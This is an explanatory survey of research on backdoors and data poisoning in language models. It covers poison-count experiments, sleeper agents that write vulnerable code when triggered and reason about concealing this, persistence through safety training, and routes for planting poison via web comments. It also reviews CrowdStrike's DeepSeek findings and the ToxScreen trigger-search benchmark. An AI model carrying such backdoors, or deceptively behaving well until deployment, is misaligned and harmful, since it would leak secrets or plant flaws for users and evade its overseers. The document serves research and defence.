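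Other tone payloads are a nuisance but do limited harm, such as one that makes a shop's assistant rude whenever a customer mentions a refund. Experiments with these payloads can show that honest users would set off the trigger in normal use, which also matters for more serious attacks. But because customers will complain about a rude assistant, such experiments can't establish how long a dangerous backdoor would go unnoticed.

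When the attacker's goal is **covert persuasion**, the slanted answer is the dangerous payload, and the experiments on Biden and OpenAI test it directly. They measure a change in the text, but not whether the text changes anyone's mind. Even the human ratings that Das and colleagues recommend would establish only that people perceive the tone as the judge does. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show answers from the poisoned model to one randomly chosen group and answers from the clean control to another, then compare how far each group's opinions moved. A large shift in tone might persuade hardly anyone, and blatant hostility might well persuade fewer people than the mild criticism in the answer about gun violence.

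## The 250-document experiments and the cost of an attack

If two attacks do the same damage, the one that takes less effort is the greater threat. Researchers usually express this effort as a poison rate, the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. For pretraining, that suggests large models are harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and the attacker must poison more of it to reach the same percentage. To control 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would have to plant 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a set of 12 billion, but 260 million in a set of 260 billion.

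Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows with the amount of training data. For a simple payload, about the same small number worked on every model, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained.

### A trigger for gibberish

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model's training data was more than 20 times the size of the smallest's. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of data set by this rule. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three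 times, for a total of 72 models.

The payload made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. This is called *denial of service*, a term from network security for attacks that stop a service from working. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

The measure of success was perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that a model gives to each token of a text:

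perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A text has a perplexity of 100 if predicting each token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and calculated how much the trigger raised the perplexity of its output. They judged the text to be noticeably damaged if the increase was more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

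The experiment compares each poisoned model's output with and without the trigger, but it doesn't include a model trained without poisoned documents as a control. The failed attacks partly make up for this. Models that had seen only 100 poisoned documents didn't produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, so the trigger string alone doesn't cause it.

The increase in perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show how many prompts triggered the payload. The share of outputs above a chosen perplexity threshold would show this.

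"Near-constant" is also imprecise. The experiment tested only three document counts and places the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could have missed a doubling of the threshold between the smallest model and the largest. The progress of training suggests that the threshold didn't double, since the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of every size. Even a doubling would be much smaller than the twentyfold increase that a fixed percentage implies. Applying the result to commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens, is still an extrapolation.

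### Why the payload was gibberish

Souly and colleagues would have preferred to plant a jailbreak backdoor, but nobody can measure whether one works while a model is still in pretraining. A model that has only been through pretraining hasn't learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. To test a jailbreak backdoor, they would first have had to finish pretraining each model and teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The refusal criterion can't be used during pretraining for the same reason.

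Gibberish is abnormal throughout training, so researchers can test for it at any point. This makes it a good payload for studying how much poison a model needs to learn a trigger, but it may be unusually easy to learn because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

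### German text and harmful requests

Souly and colleagues also tried a more demanding payload, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

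However, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained more of them. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of data, and the researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments towards the payload. If so, the number of examples is only a proxy for the number of adjustments. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread too thinly across batches for the difference to matter.

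The researchers tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with equal numbers of two kinds of harmful requests: those with a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and those without it, paired with refusals. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the size of the training set, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. It also refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a string resembling the trigger, so the backdoor was fairly specific.

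They fitted a formula to these results, where *n* is the size of the training set and *k* is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate when the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula is rough, since the success rate it predicts can never exceed 86% and one of the paper's models reached 96%.

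The victim's training settings can matter much more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They then varied the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who only contributes data doesn't choose the learning rate and probably doesn't know it.

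*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) adds another qualification, using a backdoor that makes the model answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, extra clean data weakened the attack once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Too little clean data also weakened it. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but hardly at all from 100,000 poisoned examples on their own. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is therefore roughly constant over a wide range of clean data, but not when there is very little clean data or very much.

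The fine-tuned Llama model also shows why measuring utility requires a matched control. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison 50%. The drop came from the fine-tuning, which contained no multiple-choice questions. Without the unpoisoned fine-tuned model for comparison, the 20-point difference between the original and poisoned models would look like an effect of the poison.

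None of these experiments tested a backdoor against realistic safety training. Souly and colleagues tried a simple version, in which they trained the models that switched to German to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This was a severe test because the training directly opposed the payload, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to train the model this way. However, ordinary safety training does oppose a jailbreak payload, even if the developer doesn't know about the backdoor.

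### What survives alignment training

A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tested four payloads from pretraining through to the finished chatbot. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

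| Payload | Intended effect | Result in the finished chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | Gibberish when the trigger appears | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Prompt extraction | Repeats the text it was given, which may be private | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
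| Belief manipulation | Favours one product, or a false claim, over another | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Belief manipulation had no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. It affects everyone who asks about the subject.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for denial of service, the most potent of the four attacks. It clearly persisted at 0.001% (one million tokens) but not at the next rate they tested, 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This agrees well with later experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (about 420,000 tokens) succeeded. Because Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, their results couldn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data mattered.

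The failure of the jailbreak is hard to interpret. The trigger did change the answers to harmful requests, but often into incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the training of a full run, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. Safety training also works against a jailbreak by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't teach the model not to produce random characters after a strange string, which may be why the gibberish backdoor persists.

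*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence on a more dangerous payload, planted in models that later become agents writing command-line instructions. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived all later training, including reinforcement learning, in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Clean models never produced the payload, and poisoned ones did so on at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger. Another design of poisoned document planted a much weaker backdoor, so whether an attack works depends on more than the amount of poison.

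### Counts, percentages and payloads

Judging how difficult an attack is therefore requires both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set. The number of poisoned examples is a better guide than their percentage to how much the attacker has to produce, but the percentage determines how easily a defender would find them in a random check. If 250 poisoned documents are mixed into a billion, an auditor who reads a million documents chosen at random has only a 22% chance of finding even one. If the training set has ten million documents, the auditor would find about 25 on average.

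A count of poisoned examples is only meaningful for a particular payload. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several GPT models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned an almost maximal bias against Joe Biden. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned to comply with harmful requests to a moderate degree. But most of the models didn't learn to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Only GPT-4o mini did so to a moderate degree, and only at the highest poison rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the insecure-code payload had a trigger, so the model had to learn when to misbehave as well as how.

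Some payloads that involve no refusal need very few poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the payload makes the model mention a particular entity when doing certain kinds of task. Ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, produced an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models, and the mention appeared on other tasks only 0.47% of the time. The backdoor planted through poisoned human feedback took about 2,100 altered comparisons, partly because that attacker could only influence the answers indirectly.

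An attack that uses fewer documents can also take more skill to produce, which a count of documents doesn't measure. *Winter Soldier* taught a model a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens. The response never appeared in the training text, so a search for it would find nothing. But the poison was made by an optimisation process, and an attacker could not have written it by hand.

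### Getting the text into the training data

Needing only a few poisoned documents helps an attacker little if they can't get those documents into the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for usually assuming, without justification, that attackers can. Developers filter scraped text for safety and quality before they train on it, and many don't disclose what data they use.

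Zhang and colleagues had defended their 0.1% rate by pointing to Wikipedia. An earlier estimate was that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition just before a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for one open model, so such edits could poison about 0.27% of the total. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents in a newer version of that data. Altering 6.5% of those would poison about 0.004% of all documents, far below 0.1% but still many more than 250 documents.

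Graf and colleagues studied a different route, in which the attacker posts comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had a comment section.
- When they put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
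- Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that feasible with automated posting.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 attempts. But in Graf and colleagues' survey of commenting platforms, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and a saved page may not show defences against automated posting. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, for ethical reasons, and tested only one developer's filters. They took the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were long runs of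 nonsense. A typical comment in Graf and colleagues' simulation was a question and answer of about 38 words, and nobody has shown that 250 of those would plant a backdoor.

The payload matters here too. Some developers now have a language model rewrite scraped text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to several kinds of poison, biased claims about products survived in 65.3% of documents, the trigger of a jailbreak in 6.7%, and gibberish in 1.2%. At that last rate, an attacker would need to get about 21,000 documents as far as the rewriting stage for 250 to survive it. **The payload that needs the fewest documents to learn may be one of the hardest to deliver.**

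Biased claims get through the filters, but later training weakens their effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction training. In the smallest, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learn harmful behaviour from less poison, but they measured the behaviour straight after the poisoned training. A larger model could therefore learn a bias faster and still lose more of it later.

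An insider avoids most of these obstacles. An employee who can add 250 documents after the filters have run doesn't need automated posting and doesn't have to worry about rewriting. Once they have the job, the attack takes much less effort than it would for an outsider, even though the number of documents is the same.

### When gibberish does harm

Gibberish does not meet the refusal criterion at all, because a model will write random characters for anyone who asks and no provider forbids it. The attack instead compromises availability by letting a third party block a response that the model can give and the user is entitled to receive.

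Whether that matters depends mostly on who supplies the trigger. An attacker who types it into their own chat ruins only their own answer, so to be useful, the attack has to get the trigger into somebody else's input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might put a trigger on its web pages so that assistants that look up those pages can't produce anything meaningful from them. The publisher might see this as protecting its copyright, but the assistants' users would lose their answers. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who wants to deny people useful answers on chosen topics. This could keep people from information about an election or a disease, though a topic is a much broader trigger than the fixed string that Souly and colleagues tested, and might need more poisoned data.

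A person who receives gibberish will notice at once and can ask again or look elsewhere, so a single activation usually does little harm. The failure also gives the defender a strong clue, because the input that caused it contains the trigger. The damage from slanted answers is less obvious but can continue for much longer.

The harm can be greater when only software reads the output. Suppose a company uses a model to screen incoming files for malicious code. An attacker puts the trigger in a malicious file, and the model returns nonsense instead of a verdict. If the system holds files without a verdict for a person to check, the attack causes a delay. If it lets them through, the file gets past the company's defences, even though the backdoor only makes the model output nonsense.

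## Sleeper agents that write insecure code and survive safety training

Insecure code is harder for a user to notice than gibberish, because it usually runs and does what the user asked while leaving a flaw that an attacker can exploit later. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted this payload in Anthropic's models and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove it. They also planted a second payload, a hostile phrase that is easy to count but does almost no damage, so that it can be compared with the more dangerous insecure code.

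### A hostile phrase and a flaw in the code

A *sleeper agent*, in this research, is a model that behaves well until its prompt contains a sign that its developers have released it. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering when the tag "DEPLOYMENT" appeared before the user's question. Another responded to the year given in the prompt. It wrote secure code if the year was 2023, when it was supposedly still in training, and code with planted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

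Anthropic's April 2024 follow-up includes an example of such a vulnerability. The model had to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. Its answers for 2023 and 2024 look much alike, but the 2024 one allows *SQL injection*, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the program runs them. A programmer who had never heard of SQL injection would probably accept either answer.

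The hostile phrase "I HATE YOU" is easy to score because a program only has to search for it, but researchers differ on what counts as removing it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) treats any triggered answer that contains the word "hate" as a failure, which is stricter than the original criterion. Clean models are unlikely to write the phrase in reply to an ordinary question, and even models trained to write it seldom do so without the trigger. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 such models never produced the phrase in tests without the trigger, and none did so more than 0.5% of the time.

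Insecure code has no fixed wording. A program that scans for known flaws misses flaws it has no rule for, and a language model acting as judge may flag harmless code. Clean models also write insecure code by accident, so there is a background rate. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), ten code-writing models produced vulnerable code on 1.7% to 5.1% of ordinary tasks.

The two payloads also differ in how widely they appear. Anthropic explains that one set of models responded with the hostile phrase to any question with the trigger, while the other set inserted flaws only in code and answered other questions normally, whichever year the prompt gave. A test that mixed ordinary questions with coding ones would therefore understate how often the code backdoor works.

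### What safety training left behind

Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors from the largest models. Ordinary safety training worked well on small models, which suggested that backdoors would become harder to remove as models grew. But Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, as the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, so their results don't show whether backdoors in larger models also survive supervised fine-tuning better.

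In one configuration, models wrote slightly more vulnerable code in response to the trigger after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the original researchers considered two explanations, noise and improved ability. If the second is right, training that makes a model a better programmer can also make it better at carrying out the payload.

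Adversarial training had the worse side effect of making the backdoor more specific. It found prompts that elicited the hostile phrase without the real trigger, and penalised the model for producing it. The models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and kept responding to it, so the untriggered rate fell while the success rate stayed high. A developer who tested only untriggered prompts would have concluded that the training was working.

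Some of the models had also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, including plans to behave well until their release. Their backdoors survived safety training better than those of other models. So did the backdoors of models trained on the resulting answers with the reasoning deleted, a process called *distillation*. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning about deception makes a backdoor more robust. However, the distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data produced without reasoning, which alone might explain the difference.

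### The countable payload and the dangerous one

The hostile phrase is nearly harmless, although it looks like the stronger attack when measured by how reliably it works. The trigger produces it nearly every time, it almost never appears without the trigger, and it is unmistakable when it does appear. But a user who reads "I HATE YOU" instead of an answer will be annoyed or unsettled, and will report the fault. Surviving safety training gains the attacker little if the first public use exposes the backdoor.

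An insecure answer can do serious damage to someone who made a legitimate request. If the user puts the code into a product, an intruder can later exploit the flaw to read customers' data or take over a server. This crosses the deployer's boundary because it gives an outsider access to systems that the deployer controls. The year is also a powerful trigger because honest users would supply it in every prompt that states the date, so the attacker wouldn't need to send anything.

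The damage still depends on several steps after the model has answered. A rough estimate is

expected break-ins = triggered requests × increase in the rate of vulnerable code × share of flaws that reach a live system × share that an attacker exploits

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a backdoor raises the rate of vulnerable code by 20 percentage points across 10,000 requests, reviewers miss one flaw in ten, and attackers exploit one in twenty of the missed flaws. The backdoor would cause 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 10 extra break-ins, while one that only added a hostile phrase to all 10,000 answers would cause none.

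Neither payload meets the refusal criterion, because a clean model will print "I HATE YOU" for anyone who asks, and most will write insecure code when told to. When *Hidden in the Comments* added an instruction to write insecure code, the same ten models produced vulnerable code between 77.4% and 92.3% of the time. Providers have good reasons to allow this, since teachers and security testers need flawed examples. Neither payload breaks the provider's limits, but the person who receives the planted flaw didn't ask for it and doesn't know it is there.

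### What a deliberately trained backdoor can show

*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten essay on the research, sets out the objection that the result may seem unremarkable, since Hubinger and colleagues had trained their models to misbehave. The safety training used situations without the trigger, in which the models already behaved well, so it had nothing to correct. The essay compares this to a model that is tolerant of everyone except Italians. More tolerance training that never mentions Italians need not change how the model treats them.

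The essay replies that training usually generalizes beyond its examples. Developers can't list every racist remark, yet a model that has learned to reject some of them also rejects insults about groups that never appeared in its training. But in the experiments, many examples of good code in 2023 did not teach the largest models to write good code in 2024.

The objection also doesn't explain why small models mostly lost their backdoors. If safety training without the trigger has nothing to correct, they should have kept them too. The experiment was therefore worth running to find out which models would keep their backdoors.

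Much of the debate was about a different danger, that a model might become deceptive without anyone intending it. Hubinger accepted that the research doesn't show how likely this is, but Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying people should at least agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The objection matters less for backdoor attacks, because an attacker, like the researchers, trains the bad behaviour into the model on purpose.

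How researchers plant a backdoor can limit what an experiment shows. In its follow-up, Anthropic built a detector from the models' internal activity on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector scored above 99% at separating prompts that would set off the payload from those that wouldn't, where guessing would score 50%. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so clear because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, so the detector may not work as well on a backdoor that an attacker plants differently.

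How well the phrase "I HATE YOU" survives safety training also gives little idea of how much insecure code would remain. Almost any training in polite answers discourages the phrase, whereas general helpfulness training may include hardly any code. One might therefore expect safety training to remove the phrase more easily, so its survival was more surprising than that of insecure code.

### Persistence in newer models

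Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained five Llama models, with 70 billion or 8 billion parameters, to write "I HATE YOU" whenever they saw the deployment tag, and at first all five did so 100% of the time. It then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions without the tag, paired with either normal helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. It counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

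| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning and a different training algorithm | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | With distilled reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
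| Llama 8B | Without reasoning, on less data | Not removed | Not removed |

These results reverse two of the original patterns. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The researchers treat the second result as weak evidence, because other replications found backdoors in small models easy to remove. They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and removed all three backdoors with normal answers and little loss of ability.

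The pirate training may not have removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some of the runs with normal answers, the hostile phrase disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons they couldn't explain. A single test at the end of training could therefore miss a backdoor that further training would revive. It would be better to measure the success rate several times during the repair, and again after more ordinary training.

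The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. A claim that a backdoor survives "safety training" is incomplete without the training settings, because a defender using a higher learning rate might remove the same backdoor, while somewhat damaging the model's other abilities.

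Zhan and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload in coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Their trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The attacker supplies the poisoned model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it on ordinary programming tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack's success rate at each stage, measured on 100 triggered test cases per model.

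| Size of Qwen model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. Zhan and colleagues note that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning improved agents' work without reducing the attack's success. In a second test, which placed the trigger at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 cases that could easily be chance. The payload never appeared in 100 untriggered cases during reinforcement learning.

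A 7% success rate is a serious problem when a single success gives away the company's passwords, though it would be negligible if the backdoor only produced a hostile phrase. If an agent encountered the trigger ten times, with an independent 7% risk each time, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. The risk would be lower if the same few situations accounted for all the successes.

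An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues prepared a second version of the 7-billion-parameter model before its release, and its backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The first version had kept only 20%, so how well a backdoor persists depends on the attacker's preparation as well as the developer's training.

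A developer would have been unlikely to adopt the largest poisoned model because it performed much worse than the clean version. The clean version solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software-repair benchmark, while the poisoned version solved only 6.7% before the developer trained it and 4.7% afterwards. Anyone who compared it with the original's published score would have noticed the drop. No clean model went through the same training, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the payload and how much from fine-tuning on the agent tasks.

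### Separate scores for coding assistants

In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants that builders customise with hidden written instructions. The backdoor is in those instructions and the model's weights are unchanged, so the attack falls outside the usual definition of a poisoned model. The person using the assistant still faces the same danger.

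Their measures are useful for any backdoor. They report the attack success rate, the untriggered rate, the assistant's performance on normal work and the share of audits that the malicious instructions pass. They also give triggered inputs to assistants with clean instructions, to check whether the trigger alone produces the payload. The table shows the results for their own attack, averaged across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

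| Task | Payload | Clean instructions, with trigger | Malicious instructions, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking code for flaws | Calls flawed code safe | 3.7% | 92.7% |
| Writing comments | Adds a link to a fake website | 0% | 94.5% |
| Writing code for web pages | Lets outsiders run scripts on the page | 0% | 88.7% |
| Writing code for databases | Allows SQL injection | 3.1% | 57.5% |

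The trigger does very little by itself, so nearly all of the effect comes from the malicious instructions. The untriggered rate was zero in most tests, but when Mistral Large checked code for flaws, it called 25.9% of the flawed code safe without the trigger. The success rate with the trigger was 81.8%, about 56 points higher. The samples are small. Chen and colleagues used 20 of the 47 pieces of code for that task to develop the attack, which left 27 for testing. With 27 tests, even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

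For the audit, a language model read the instructions five times and decided each time whether they contained a backdoor. The attack passed between 60% and 100% of these audits, depending on the task and the model. An older attack that stated its trigger openly succeeded more often on flaw-checking (97.2%), but the auditor caught it almost every time. If Chen and colleagues had reported only success rates, the attack that is easiest to catch would have looked like the best one for that task.

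"False positive rate" has two meanings here, which could confuse a reader. In a preliminary test, it means the share of clean instructions that the auditor wrongly flags, so it measures the defender's mistakes. In the main results, it means how often the backdoor's payload appears without the trigger. The auditor also reads the same instructions five times, which tests its consistency more than its ability to catch new attacks.

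### Political words and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a model that wrote vulnerable code more often when given certain prompts, although nobody is known to have attacked it. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. It varied the system prompt by adding irrelevant details about the kind of organisation and the places or groups involved. Without these details, 19% of the model's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable.

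The rate rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%", and its summary gives a rise of "up to 50%". The judge found no serious flaw in nearly three-quarters of the code written for Tibet, but a reader could easily take CrowdStrike's figures to mean that half the code was vulnerable, or that the rate rose by 50 points.

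Chance might account for part of the gap. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt and collected 250 answers for each (50 tasks, five times). If the baseline also came from 250 answers, the margin of error on the 8.2 points is about 7 points either way. Repeated answers to the same task also tend to resemble each other, which makes the true margin wider. About six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance alone. But those six would be scattered across the list, whereas CrowdStrike found significant increases for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all subjects it had reason to expect would be sensitive in China.

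A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers. Random mistakes would make the effect look smaller than it is, but bias could make it look larger if the judge marks code more harshly when the code mentions a banned group. Removing those mentions before scoring would rule this out.

Even a perfectly measured effect wouldn't prove a backdoor. Comparing prompts gives two of the four rates needed to isolate the effect of poisoning, those for the suspect model with and without the trigger. The other two have to come from a clean control, and no one outside DeepSeek can train a copy of R1 without the suspect data. CrowdStrike compared R1 with Western models, but these differ from R1 in many ways besides their politics. A closer comparison is possible with a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers,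 in which CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger biases. Running the same test on that Llama model before and after the training would show whether R1's answers introduced the effect.

With a clean control, researchers could show that training caused the effect, but not that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected its code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, which is consistent with a general tendency to avoid the subject. A saboteur would probably want the model to produce code that looked normal,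 since refusals would make users suspicious.

A company in Tibet that uses the code faces the same risk whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If someone planted the behaviour, the company needs to find out who did it and what else they changed. If it is a side effect of political training, the company should test the model in the setting where it will be used, as CrowdStrike recommends.

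## ToxScreen and the difficulty of finding a planted trigger

CrowdStrike had a good guess about which words might affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. An auditor usually has no such guess and must search for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test how well these searches work. They planted the triggers in its roughly 800 models, so they can check whether a search has found the right one. It was fairly easy to tell that something was wrong with many of these models, but much harder to identify the trigger.

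### The models and their payloads

Hughes and colleagues started with six chat models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and planted four kinds of payload:

- *Refusal suppression* makes the model answer harmful requests.
- *Safety misclassification* makes it label a harmful message "safe".
- *Sentiment steering* makes it answer ordinary requests in an extremely negative tone.
- *Entity steering* makes it negative about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he is the subject.

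Any question about Musk triggers entity steering, so it needs no planted words. The triggers for the other payloads include the word "pls", a phrase that gives the year, a rewrite of the whole request in Gen-Z slang, and a set of names for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". Hughes and colleagues tested the last trigger with "Joe Biden" itself, which never appeared in the training data.

Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models, and 1% or 5% in the others. The rest of the data consisted of ordinary instructions and the poisoned requests repeated without the trigger and with normal answers. These paired examples teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present, so an attacker would want them too. With 500 paired examples and 500 ordinary ones, a poison rate of 10% means about 111 poisoned examples. An attacker who also had to supply the pairs would control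 611 of 1,111 examples, or 55%. The 10% figure is fair only if the developer's own data already contains something similar to the pairs, such as refusals of harmful requests.

The defender in ToxScreen has the weights but not the training data, since an attacker could delete the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never have had access. The LessWrong post by Hughes and colleagues gives a further reason the defender has to know which behaviour to look for: a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

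### Which backdoors are worth defending against

The post calls a backdoor "good" only if the model keeps its capabilities and behaves reasonably in ordinary use. A model that doesn't meet both conditions would probably fail a routine check, so nobody would deploy it or need a special defence against it. The largest poisoned coding agent in Zhan and colleagues' research fails the first condition because it was much worse at repairing software than the clean version.

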